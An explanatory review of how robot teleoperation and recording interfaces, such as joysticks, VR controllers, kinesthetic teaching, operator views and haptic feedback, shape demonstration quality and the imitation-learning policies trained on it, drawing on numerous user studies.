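# Demonstration quality under unfamiliar robot teleoperation and recording interfaces

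## How people show tasks to robots and what the robot learns from it

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching robots by example. A person performs a task, and a learning algorithm uses a recording of the performance so that the robot can do the task on its own. The recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of observations, such as camera images and joint angles, paired with actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that this approach is useful because people sometimes find it easier or safer to show a behavior than to program it or write down a numerical score that captures it.

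A demonstrator is the person who performs the task, and is called an operator when controlling the robot through a device. The interface between the demonstrator's intention and the stored data consists of the control device, the rule that turns its signals into robot motion, the operator's view of the scene, and the recorder. When the device is new to the operator, the recording reflects both the operator's intention and their limited ability to carry it out with that device.

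Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person using a joystick to make an assistive robot arm carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could keep the cup roughly level, but this person is new to the joystick and can only stop the cup from turning over. The robot therefore records a demonstration in which coffee spills, even though the person didn't want to spill any.

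### Ways to give a demonstration

The most direct method is kinesthetic teaching, in which the demonstrator moves the robot's arm by hand. The motors support the arm's weight but otherwise give way, so a person can guide a gripper holding a cup across the table. Because the demonstrator moves the arm, there are no motor commands to record, only positions. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, therefore reset the scene, had the robot replay the recorded positions as targets, and stored the commands from that second run. Replay also keeps the demonstrator's hands out of the camera images. It works less well when the robot has to press on something, because the recorded positions don't include how hard the person pushed.

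Teleoperation means controlling the robot through a device. The device closest to kinesthetic teaching is the leader arm, a second arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot follows. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a leader arm with the same joints as the robot gives intuitive and precise control, particularly for two-armed work, but requires specialized hardware. *Pixel* (2026), a recent robot system, has a leader arm for fine tabletop tasks and virtual-reality (VR) controllers for whole-body movements. Even with the leader arm, its software converts the arm's joint angles into targets for the robot instead of using them directly.

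A SpaceMouse is a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the robot's hand in six directions. The push sets the hand's direction and speed, and the hand stops when the operator lets go. Joysticks and gamepads work similarly but usually offer fewer directions at once. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, watched eight people use a gamepad and found that they had to split each movement into separate translation and rotation commands and think about which button to press next. Carrying a cup level while moving it sideways requires translation and rotation at the same time.

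With a VR controller, the operator moves a tracked handle. In Li and colleagues' setup, the operator holds down a button, and the robot's hand copies the handle's displacement from its pose when the button was pressed. Releasing the button freezes the robot, so the operator can return a twisted wrist to a comfortable angle and press again. Large rotations take several such rounds. Hand tracking instead follows the operator's bare hand with a camera or other sensor. In Vanc and colleagues' version, participants closed their hand to engage the robot and opened it to disengage. Some participants reported that the tracker lost their hand.

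Two further methods need no robot during recording. In one, the demonstrator does the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera and motion sensors, and software later converts the gripper's path into robot commands. In the other, demonstrators film their own hands at work, usually from the head or chest. *Hand2Robot* (2026) describes such a system, which was motivated by a comparison with only three people in which data quality from an unfamiliar controller depended heavily on the operator. Neither method requires the demonstrator to learn to drive a robot. The difficulty is instead in converting the recording into robot commands, because a robot has different joints and fingers, and a path that suited a human arm may be outside its reach.

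Scale is one reason to use these robot-free methods. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* lists just under 3,000 hours for AgiBot World Beta, one of the larger collections of real robot data, and 967,000 hours for HumanNet, a collection of human video. The two figures are not directly comparable, because human video contains no robot commands.

### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behavioral cloning is the simpler way to use a demonstration. The algorithm trains a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. In a common version, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible over all recorded pairs of state s and action a:

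−Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The term π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. The sum shrinks as the policy assigns higher probability to the demonstrator's actions, whatever they were. If the operator's hand jerked as the cup began to lean, the policy is trained to reproduce the jerk at that moment.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly makes the strong textbook assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the data show the correct action for each state. In practice, behavior cloning can tolerate some error, because scattered mistakes partly cancel when many demonstrations cover the same situation, though mistakes in a consistent direction do not.

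A policy trained to copy demonstrations also makes small errors of its own, which carry the robot into situations the demonstrator never entered, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. This is why the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error in imitating the data does not guarantee success when the policy runs. For example, if a very steady operator never lets the cup lean, the demonstrations don't show how to right it.

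Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the reward function, a numerical statement of what the demonstrator wants, that best explains the demonstrations. For the cup, the function might add up a penalty for tilt and a penalty for time, each with an unknown weight. The algorithm usually alternates between adjusting the weights and finding the behavior that scores best under them, until the recorded behavior looks like a sensible way to earn a high score. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. Cloning might reproduce a right turn at one intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. Reward inference could identify the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to new streets.

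The same textbook notes that the problem has no unique answer. Many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, including one that scores every behavior at zero, so each algorithm needs an extra principle for choosing among them. It also needs a model of how the demonstrator behaves. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, identify the standard model as near-optimality, meaning that the person does almost the best thing for their goal and any departures are random noise or a known bias. Jonnavittula and Losey identify a second assumption, that the person could have demonstrated anything the robot is physically able to do. Under both assumptions, a spilled cup is evidence that the person did not mind spilling. A cloned policy would repeat the spill in similar situations, whereas a robot that learned the wrong reward function could try to spill in situations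 nobody had demonstrated.

### From intention to stored data

An operator who wants to move coffee across a table without spilling it intends the robot to move steadily to the right with its gripper level. To produce this motion, the operator pushes a stick with their thumb. The device mapping converts the push into a command, such as a certain speed to the right, and the robot carries it out as well as its joints and motors allow. The recorder then stores part of what happened, typically images, joint angles and commands at fixed intervals. The goal and the intended motion both come before anything reaches the recorder.

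Li and colleagues compress this chain into one line:

(s, a) ~ φ_x(π_H(s), ρ)

- s is the state at one moment. In their experiments it consists of two camera images and the arm's own position readings.
- a is the action stored with that state: the desired change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a signal to open or close it.
- The sign ~ means "is a sample from", since the same situation need not produce the same action twice.
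- π_H is the human's internal policy, what the person would have the robot do in state s.
- ρ is the dynamics of the environment, written in full as ρ(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s.
- φ_x is the modifier that the interface applies to the person's policy, and x is a label for the interface, such as "joystick" or "kinesthetic".

Behavioral cloning fits a policy to the pairs on the left, so it approximates π_H as altered by φ_x. The pairs alone are not enough to separate π_H from the effect of φ_x. For example, Li and colleagues note that joystick-style controllers make it easy to move in straight lines. If a cup travels along straight segments, its path may reflect the joystick rather than the operator's intent.

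The formula simplifies two things that matter for newcomers. First, it makes the person's choice depend only on the current state. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that people's actions also depend on what they did a moment ago and on the device in their hands. Second, the label x identifies the interface but not the person, although the same paper describes large differences between operators, which appear as longer recordings, noisier movement and missed grasps. For an unfamiliar device, φ is better treated as specific to each combination of person and interface, and as changing while the person practices.

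### Three faults behind one tilted cup

If the cup tips to the left in the recording and coffee spills, at least three different faults could have caused it.

The operator may have misunderstood the controls. When the cup began to lean left, the operator twisted the stick to the right, expecting the gripper to turn right as seen from the chair. But the mapping defines rotation from the gripper's side, and the gripper was facing the operator, so the cup leaned further. Reddy and colleagues analyze errors of this type, which they compare to skidding on an icy road, where the driver's expectations about the car no longer hold. An operator's internal model of the controls is what they believe each input will make the robot do, and an action can be close to optimal under that model but poor in reality.

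The error may also have been a slip of the hand. In an example from Jonnavittula and Losey, the operator understood the controls and had the right plan but pressed up instead of right.

The device may also have prevented the motion or made it very awkward. In the user study by Jonnavittula and Losey, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer an arm with seven joints. For the coffee task, the researchers coupled the arm's translation to its rotation, so moving across the table tilted the cup. No participant could have kept it level, however well they understood the task or handled the joystick. A person's choice set is the set of demonstrations they can give with a particular interface, and here it did not include carrying the cup level. On a less restrictive device, an expert might keep the cup level by rapidly alternating between moving and straightening it, while a newcomer might not,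 so the choice set depends on skill as well as hardware.

The three faults can look identical in a single recording, but they differ over repeated attempts. Slips cause errors in different directions. An operator with a wrong belief pushes the cup the same way each time until they notice and correct the belief. Practice does not remove a limit of the device.

Some evidence suggests that most bad recordings come from trouble carrying out the task rather than confusion about it. In a small study, Vanc and colleagues had a robot replay what eight participants had recorded with three interfaces. The most common failures were slipping grasps, imprecise alignment, missing final placements and incomplete cable wrapping. Misunderstandings of the goal were less common.

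### What counts as a good demonstration

People who call a demonstration good may mean that the task succeeded, that a policy can learn from it, or that it shows what the person wanted. Success is the easiest standard to check, but also the weakest. *RoboGrade* (2026) found that in training sets containing only successful episodes, 57–58% of the episodes included retries or harm (collisions, drops, and objects knocked over or moved).

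Completing a task without a collision does not ensure that a policy can learn from the demonstration either. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) tested this in simulation by training policies on sets of 30 scripted demonstrations of grasping and peg insertion, all successful and collision-free. When the path, contact angle or timing varied within a set, the policies' success rate was on average 70 percentage points lower than with consistent sets. They used one learning method and a small, fixed number of demonstrations, so the figure indicates how large the gap can be and should not be taken as typical.

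One reason for the gap is that people rely on sight, touch and quick correction, which the robot may lack. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) reports that some strategies worked for the demonstrator but were unreliable for the trained policy, and that people may find such strategies hard to recognize. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task in which the demonstrations perceived as higher quality led to brittle strategies when the policy ran.

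People demonstrate a task differently when they are trying to reveal its goal. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to move through a grid of colored tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from watching them crossed several safe colors and even looped back and forth between them, which showed which tiles were safe. A standard reward-inference algorithm learned more from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes, but a policy trained to imitate them would have copied the loops.

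A quick, direct carry may deliver the coffee without showing that the cup must stay level, because it might have stayed level by luck. An operator could show this by keeping the cup level and taking a longer path around an obstacle, when tilting the cup would have allowed a shorter one. This requires more control of the arm than a newcomer to the joystick has yet, and an accidental detour can look the same in the recording as a deliberate one.

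## How control devices change the movements people record

For most devices, how the interface alters an intended movement depends largely on whether the operator's hand sets the robot's speed or its position.

A SpaceMouse controls the gripper's speed, so a steady push moves it in a straight line and a steady twist keeps it turning for as long as the task requires. Curves are harder because the operator has to keep changing the push, and sudden movements are harder still. The operator also has to remember what the knob's directions are relative to. On one of the two robots in Smith and Kennedy's *Towards Accessible Robot Control* (2024), a push moved the gripper relative to the robot's base, but a twist turned it relative to its own current orientation, so the same twist could look quite different to the operator once the gripper had turned.

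A VR controller sets position. Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, compute each movement of the gripper from the latest movement of the hand:

a_t = α(P_t − P_{t−1})

Here P_t is the position of the hand at time t, and α is a scaling factor. A curved sweep or a flick of the hand produces the same kind of motion in the gripper. Rotation works less well. The operator may have to engage and release the controller several times to turn a glass upside down, which adds stops to the recording that the task does not need.

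With kinesthetic teaching, the demonstrator has no mapping to learn and can feel through the arm when a joint reaches its limit or the gripper touches something. Li and colleagues consider this feedback the method's main benefit over teleoperation. However, Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) say in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* that the standard control schemes for hand-guiding make the operator work harder than necessary and restrict the motions they can show. Vanc and colleagues add that the demonstrator has to think about the whole arm as well as the gripper, because a posture that suits one step can leave the arm badly placed for the next.

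### Policies trained on data from three devices

Li and colleagues tested how far such differences carry over into a trained policy, using a seven-joint arm and three tasks. In Open Drawer, the robot lines up with a knob, grasps it and pulls straight back. In Flip Glass, it picks up a glass, turns it 180 degrees and puts it down elsewhere, which takes the arm close to its joint limits. In Push Sanitizer, it presses the top of a sanitizer bottle hard enough to dispense some.

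One person, who had used none of the devices before, gave all the training demonstrations after practicing equally with kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. They recorded 100 demonstrations per device for each task, 900 in total. To keep conditions as similar as possible, they switched devices every ten demonstrations and marked the starting positions.

The researchers trained diffusion policies on this data. A diffusion policy refines random numbers, step by step, into a short sequence of actions that fits what the robot currently observes. These policies predicted 16 actions at a time, and the robot carried out the first eight before the policy predicted again. The researchers tested each policy in 20 trials, half in conditions like those in the training data and half in unfamiliar ones.

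Kinesthetic data produced the policies with the highest success rates in two of the tasks. The lead was large in Open Drawer, and in Flip Glass the best kinesthetic policy succeeded in 70% of trials. In Push Sanitizer, kinesthetic data did worse than teleoperation data, more because of the recording than the demonstrator.

Hand-guiding may have helped in the first two tasks because it produced smoother actions with higher action consistency, meaning that the recorded actions were more alike when the arm was in similar positions. Teleoperation produced more spread-out paths, which offer some protection against covariate shift.

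Li and colleagues therefore tried mixing a little kinesthetic data with more VR data for Open Drawer and Flip Glass. The mixed datasets covered more varied states than data from any single device, and policies trained on them had success rates 20% higher on average than policies trained on one device's data. But the gain over the best alternative could be much smaller. In Flip Glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, against 70% for 100 kinesthetic ones, a difference of one trial in 20. A stronger reason to mix is that it achieved at least comparable results with much less hand-guiding, which is tiring and requires a replay after every demonstration.

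These policy results all come from a single demonstrator who had practiced with every device before recording. Li and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 computer science or engineering students, six of whom rated themselves experts in training robot policies, but they trained no policies on the participants' demonstrations. They excluded the six non-experts from the analysis of data quality because those recordings were too noisy and varied too much from person to person. The study therefore compares the devices only for practiced users, although the excluded recordings could have shown how the comparison changes for newcomers.

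In Li and colleagues' user study, participants practiced with each device until they felt confident, which took considerably less time with kinesthetic teaching than with the two teleoperation devices (p = 0.038). After recording five successful demonstrations per device on each of two tasks, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They found kinesthetic teaching the least mentally demanding and the least frustrating, but also the most physically demanding. Most preferred it for controlling the arm in a specific task, though most said they would choose teleoperation for collecting data on a large scale.

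### Why a replayed push loses its force

When Li and colleagues replay a hand-guided demonstration, they calculate the command at each moment as

a_t = p_t^demo − p_t^replay

where p_t^demo is the gripper's pose at time t while the person was guiding it, and p_t^replay is its pose at the same point in the replay. In free space this works, because moving the gripper by the difference puts it where the person had put it.

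Replaying recorded positions does not reproduce the force a person applied during contact. The arm's controller behaves roughly like a spring stretched between the gripper and its target, so the force is proportional to the distance between them. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter, a target one centimeter below a tabletop makes the gripper press down with three newtons. But when a person presses the gripper against the tabletop, the recorded position is at the surface however hard they press. When that position becomes the target, the distance is zero and so is the force. A sanitizer pump gives way, so the gripper sinks until the controller's weakening pull equals the pump's resistance, and it stops short of the depth the person reached.

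Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they corrected the error after the fact. If the first replay failed, they ran a second one and added this term to each command:

λ(p_{t+1}^demo − p_{t+1}^replay)

The term is the distance by which the first replay missed its next pose, multiplied by a factor λ. It moves the target beyond the recorded position, which restores some of the force. The second replay completed the task, but it doubled the replay time, and the resulting commands were jerky and poorly aligned with the actual path. The Push Sanitizer policy learned from those commands, so its weak performance is poor evidence that people press pumps badly when they guide an arm by hand. Teleoperation avoids the problem because the recorder stores the operator's command, including any commanded motion past the surface.

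A force sensor allows a more direct correction. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, put sensors at the base of two robot fingers and calculated each target as

x_f = x_o + k_f f

where x_o is the fingertip's recorded position, f is the force it applied to the object, and k_f is a constant that the researchers set by hand. The harder the demonstrator pressed, the further inside the object the target lies. Across six tasks, which included opening an earphone case and unscrewing a nut, policies trained on these targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average. Policies trained on the recorded positions alone almost never succeeded. In 23 of 30 trials with the nut, the position-only policy managed to unscrew it by pushing on its corners but never grasped it. The correction did not have to be exact, since a single value of k_f worked for all six tasks.

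### What newcomers manage with each device

The eight people in Vanc and colleagues' study used kinesthetic teaching, a gamepad and hand tracking. Seven had never controlled a robot with hand gestures, and five had never guided one by hand. They recorded 168 demonstrations of three tasks, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that completed the task, then the average length of a demonstration.

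| Task | Kinesthetic teaching | Gamepad | Hand tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg and dropping it in a bowl | 88.0%, 17.4 s | 99.2%, 26.1 s | 92.7%, 38.2 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83.0%, 19.5 s | 80.3%, 39.2 s | 72.2%, 41.6 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24.0 s | 53.1%, 65.3 s | 48.8%, 74.8 s |

The success rates are weak evidence of a difference between the methods, because each percentage for the peg and the cable comes from only 16 demonstrations, and repeated replays of one recording are not independent tests. The gamepad led on the peg by the equivalent of about two demonstrations, and kinesthetic teaching led the gamepad on the cable by less than one. The methods differed more clearly in duration, with cable wrapping taking more than twice as long with the gamepad as by hand. The gamepad's separate commands for moving and turning also broke its paths into short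 segments. Picking up a peg from above requires little turning, which probably explains why the gamepad did so well on that task. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the mental demand of kinesthetic teaching at 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the gamepad and 3.7 for hand tracking.

Zhou and colleagues compared a VR controller with a SpaceMouse in a study of 25 people, 17 of whom had little or no experience with robots. Two tasks were static, so the robot could move slowly and stop between steps. The other two each required a single continuous motion. In one, the robot had to flip an object in a pan, and in the other it had to pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle without moving the bottle. Participants had up to five attempts at each task and stopped at their first success.

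In the static tasks, success rates with the two devices did not differ significantly (94.0% with VR and 84.0% with the SpaceMouse in one task, 77.7% and 76.7% in the other). In the pan task, participants succeeded in 31.2% of attempts with VR and in none with the SpaceMouse. In the paper task, they succeeded in 50.9% with VR and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pan result to how each device maps hand movements to robot commands. The VR controller turns a quick twist of the wrist into a sharp command, whereas the SpaceMouse smooths it into uniform motion. The VR controller's directness also caused failures in the paper task, where users often moved so abruptly that the robot hit its speed limit and stopped.

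Every participant in this study used the VR controller first, because the researchers considered that order safer. Practice with the tasks should have improved results with the SpaceMouse, so the order probably doesn't explain the VR controller's lead, though fatigue or habits from the first device could have made the SpaceMouse results worse. The study also excluded anyone who failed to stack three cubes during a three-minute training period, so it may understate the difficulties of complete newcomers.

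*TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) uses a phone's motion tracking to steer a robot arm, so the phone does the job of a VR controller. For robots with fingers, the operator straps the phone to the wrist, and its front camera tracks the hand. In a simulated kitchen, five people picked up objects and opened drawers or cabinets with the phone, a SpaceMouse and a keyboard, after two minutes of familiarization with each device. They reached a success fastest with the phone, even though all of them had used the other two devices before and none had used a system like TeleDex. The paper gives 225 trials in one place, but the procedure it describes in another would produce 300.

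In a second study by Rayyan and colleagues, seven newcomers controlled a real robot hand, and all of them completed all three tasks. A series of six pick-and-place movements took them 74 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for a person using their own hands at a pace suited to teaching. Pressing marked piano keys took 76 seconds compared with 21, and taking an object out of an egg carton took 19 seconds compared with 7. The newcomers' pick-and-place times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 seconds. In a separate test, a policy trained on 120 TeleDex demonstrations of a simulated fruit-sorting task succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, but there was no policy from another device to compare it with.

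TeleDex did less well in a later study that shares one of its authors. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which the operator uses one hand to guide the robot's arm by a handle. A webcam tracks the fingers of the other hand, and the robot's fingers copy them. They compared it with TeleDex and with AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's whole arm with a camera. Ten newcomers had one minute to practice each task and then two or three minutes to complete it as many times as possible. All five tasks involved contact, and they included erasing a whiteboard, typing on a keyboard and pulling a block out of a Jenga tower.

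Participants produced 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. With AnyTeleop, nobody erased the whiteboard or typed the three letters correctly. In videos, people struggled to judge how far the robot's hand was from the board. The robot's delayed response also made it difficult to press a key quickly, so the same key often registered several times. Because the robot, the finger control and the camera view were the same throughout, the differences come from how people moved the arm. Kim and colleagues could not separate the effects of delay, unfamiliar coordinates and missing touch. As in the study by Li and colleagues, hand-guiding lowered mental demand and raised physical demand.

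### Recording poses instead of movements

A recorder that runs continuously captures the demonstrator's hesitations and corrections. An older alternative is to store only the poses that the demonstrator selects, called keyframes, and let the robot fill in the movement between them. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, compared the two approaches with 34 students who had no robotics experience. The students guided a humanoid robot's arm and, in the keyframe version, said "Record frame" to save each pose.

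Continuous recording worked better than keyframes for tasks with a physical goal, such as inserting a block through a hole. The robot fully succeeded at the skill it had learned for 16 of the 34 participants with continuous recording and for 9 with keyframes. People using keyframes commonly forgot to record the poses that would take the arm around an obstacle. In a continuous recording, they show the detour without having to think of it as a separate step. Participants also practiced more before a continuous recording, perhaps because they knew they could not pause. Two animation experts rated gestures taught with keyframes, such as a salute, as closer to perfect than those taught with continuous recording. Akgun and colleagues link this partly to the difficulty of moving a seven-joint arm smoothly.

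Recording unnecessary movements is a more serious problem in teleoperation, and keyframes address it. In *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz had nine novices teach a robot by hand and with a pen-like device that controlled its gripper. With the device, people frequently repositioned the arm to get the task right, and the robot's learned model reproduced those extra movements as if they were part of the task. In a follow-up with 12 other people, participants using the device preferred keyframes to continuous recording, and they liked a combination of the two best.

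### Why the comparisons disagree

Breaking tasks down into movements resolves some of the disagreement about VR controllers and SpaceMice. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, Aoki and Itadera (2026) had 23 people use both devices to press buttons and to turn knobs by 180 degrees, as many times as they could in three minutes. The researchers adjusted the devices so that similar inputs produced similar speeds, and they counted only a second session, after everyone had practiced. Participants pressed more buttons with the VR controller and turned more knobs with the SpaceMouse. Turning a knob with the VR controller required large or repeated wrist movements, and people drifted away from the knob's axis.

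This seems to conflict with the pan task in Zhou and colleagues' study, which is also a rotation and which nobody completed with the SpaceMouse. But flipping something in a pan takes one short, fast turn within the wrist's range, while a knob has to turn a long way at no particular speed. A comparison that mixes such movements can easily find that no device is best overall. Smith and Kennedy tested 25 non-experts on six tasks with a SpaceMouse and a mixed-reality headset, through which users dragged a virtual copy of the gripper, and found a significant difference in task completion on only two tasks. Whether a leader arm or a VR controller is faster can also depend on the task. In the user study for *Pixel*, people tidied a pillow slightly faster with the leader arm (35.3 seconds against 39.0) and poured from a wine glass faster with the VR controller (29.1 against 36.9).

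Disagreement about hand-guiding comes more from what the researchers measured. In *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*, Dall’Alba and Boriero (2025) had 20 people program assembly tasks and concluded that a gamepad gave better demonstrations than kinesthetic teaching, meaning shorter paths, fewer waypoints and lower contact forces. Their participants took longer with the gamepad, as did those of Vanc and colleagues. The studies differ on quality because Vanc and colleagues measured whether recordings replayed successfully, which a short path with light contact does not guarantee. Neither measure establishes which data would train the better policy.

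The movements recorded also depend on who is demonstrating. Dall'Alba and Boriero found that results with the gamepad depended less on a person's physical characteristics, which suggests that part of the roughness in hand-guided data comes from the effort of moving a heavy arm. The one practiced demonstrator in Li and colleagues' study may have had little trouble with that effort, and produced smoother data by hand than with either teleoperation device. People without such practice are most likely to produce a different ranking, but these comparisons mostly measured how newcomers performed a task and did not go on to train a policy on their data. The three-person comparison in *Hand2Robot* is an exception.

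## What the operator sees and what the recording keeps

A recording can mislead a learner even when the operator controls the robot well, because operators act on what they see, feel and remember, and the recorder stores only part of that. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) gives the example of an operator who checks the gripper's position from the side before closing it. The recording contains only a front view in which something blocks the object, so the stored images don't show the operator's good reason for closing the gripper at that moment.

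Behavioral cloning averages over whatever the operator knew and the recorder missed. Let o be the stored observation and h the information that only the operator had. With plenty of data, the policy approaches

π(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | o) π_H(a | o, h)

Here π_H is the operator's own policy, and P(h | o) is how often each hidden fact h accompanied observation o in the data. If an object lay to the left in half the recordings and to the right in the other half, and the images never showed it, the learned policy will reach each way half the time. More recordings of the same kind only make the estimate of this average more accurate.

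Maniformer tested such a case with a two-armed robot that had to pick up a block with the nearer hand. The block lay outside the robot's initial view. When the operator stood in the room and could see the block, the trained policy chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials. When the operator had only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, the policy chose correctly in 53%. When the operator first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time. Matching the operator's view to the robot's was therefore not enough, because the operator could still act on memory. The policy's success rate at picking and placing the block rose less clearly, from 40% with the matched view to 60% with the search, a difference of six trials.

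### Showing the operator the robot's view

Restricting what the operator sees can improve the data even though it makes the task harder. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small wheeled robots to push boxes into a hole. An operator steered one robot with a joystick, watching either the whole area or only the video from the robot's own camera. An operator with the camera-only view can't plan around boxes behind the robot, but all the policies they compared cleared boxes substantially faster when trained on the camera-only demonstrations. The study used one well-practiced operator, and each score came from three test runs.

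A fixed camera also prevents the operator from looking around an obstacle. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a two-armed robot a movable neck and showed the operator the robot's view through a VR headset, so searching for an object became part of the demonstration. The neck moves more slowly than a person's head, and this delay could cause motion sickness. The headset therefore displays a 3D model of the scene that responds at once to head movement and updates as new camera images arrive.

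Headsets are tiring. In the Maniformer team's tests, people reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes with a headset, compared with 62 minutes with a flat screen, which can show the same camera images. Delay affects the recording as well as the operator's comfort. In a simulated reaching task with a two-centimeter target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay increased the average completion time from about 13 to 26 seconds. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and moved back, and a recorder would store these movements and pauses in the demonstration.

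### Changing how the robot's hand looks

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) kept the camera fixed and varied how the robot hand was drawn. Participants used their own tracked hand to control a simulated five-fingered robot hand, shown on a flat screen, to pick up a mug and put it in a box. A realistic robot hand blocks much of the view of the object it is grasping, so the researchers built PointHand, an interface that can draw the hand as 11 separate points at its fingertips and joints.

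They compared three renderings:

- **Real shape:** the ordinary picture of the robot hand.
- **All points:** 11 colored points, each of which brightened when it came within eight centimeters of the mug.
- **Thumb and index:** the same 11 points, but only the five on the thumb and index finger had color and brightened. The other six stayed gray.

Nineteen novices each used one rendering. Before recording, they had to practice for at least ten minutes and complete the task 20 times. One person in the all-points group hadn't completed it 20 times by the 45-minute limit and left the study, which may have made that group's results look slightly better. That left 18 novices, six per rendering. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used the real shape. Each of the 22 participants then made 100 attempts of up to 18.8 seconds, for a total of 2,200.

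The thumb-and-index group succeeded most often, in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 352 for the all-points group and 320 for the real-shape group. It also reported the lowest mental demand, at 55.8 out of 100, compared with 63.3 for the real-shape group and 80.8 for the all-points group, and its movements were the most consistent between attempts on four of five measures. But personal success rates in the novice groups had standard deviations of 17 to 26 percentage points, so one or two skilled people could account for much of the lead. The researchers ran no significance tests. The point renderings also differed from the real shape in two ways, by removing the obstruction and by adding a signal of closeness to the mug.

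The researchers then trained diffusion policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, so that no group had more training data than another. They repeated the training with five random samples and tested each policy in 60 simulated trials. One version of the policy received a point cloud of 512 points that a depth camera measured on visible surfaces, along with the wrist's pose and the finger joint angles. The depth camera always recorded the hand's real shape, regardless of what the operator saw. The other version received the positions of keypoints, which were the 11 points on the hand and two points on the mug. The table gives the operators' successes and then the policies' success rates within 400 control steps, or 20 seconds.

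| Demonstrations | Operators' successes | Point-cloud policy | Keypoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real shape | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The thumb-and-index demonstrations produced the weakest novice policy with point clouds and the strongest with keypoints. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that consistency helps a policy only if the policy can detect it. An operator who steers by the thumb and index points moves consistently relative to those points. The keypoint policy receives each point separately and always in the same order. In the point cloud, a fingertip is an unlabeled patch of surface that another finger may hide. The keypoints can be calculated from the wrist pose and joint angles, so the point-cloud policy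 didn't completely lack this information, but it probably had more trouble extracting it.

Showing the operator and the policy the same thing is not sufficient. Operators in the all-points group also saw the points that the keypoint policy received, but their data gained nothing from the switch, while the real-shape data gained 8.7 percentage points. Eleven colored points may have been too many to follow, as the high mental demand suggests.

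The evidence that keypoints improved the thumb-and-index policies is stronger than the evidence that these policies rank first. Switching to keypoints improved them by 11 points at 400 steps and helped in all five samples. Their lead over the real-shape data, however, was 14 points at 200 steps, one point at 400 and zero at 600. All five samples also came from the same six people, so they are weak evidence of how another six novices would do.

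The comparison between the two policy versions is also limited, because they differed in network design as well as inputs, and only the keypoint version received separate points for the mug. The researchers located those points using the mug's true position in the simulator, which stood in for a perfect object detector. Every group had this advantage, so it can't explain the differences between groups, but it probably inflates the gains from keypoints. The study covered only one task and one robot hand. In a small check on a physical robot, the point-cloud policies succeeded in five of ten trials with real-shape data, six with all-points data and seven with thumb-and-index data. This order differs from the one in simulation, but ten trials per group are too few to show which is right.

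### Force, touch and gaze

Ordinary recordings of camera images, joint angles and commands leave out how hard the robot grips and what the operator feels. Lack of touch can also spoil the demonstration itself. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) presents a handheld gripper that can also control a simulated or real robot. In a simulated packing task, operators handled a fragile light bulb and a heavy metal block. With touch feedback, the device locked under the operator's fingers when the simulated gripper made contact, and squeezing harder then set the grip force. Without touch feedback, operators judged their grip by eye.

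Without haptic feedback, operators squeezed the bulb with an average of 18.5 newtons, compared with 5.7 with feedback. They squeezed the block with 15.8 newtons without feedback and 22.8 with it. The policy trained on the demonstrations without feedback exceeded the bulb's breaking limit of 10 newtons in every trial. With feedback, the policy succeeded with the bulb in 94% of trials. Success with the block was similar despite the weaker grip, at 99% without feedback and 97% with it. The two versions also used different methods to command force, so feedback may not be the only cause of the difference.

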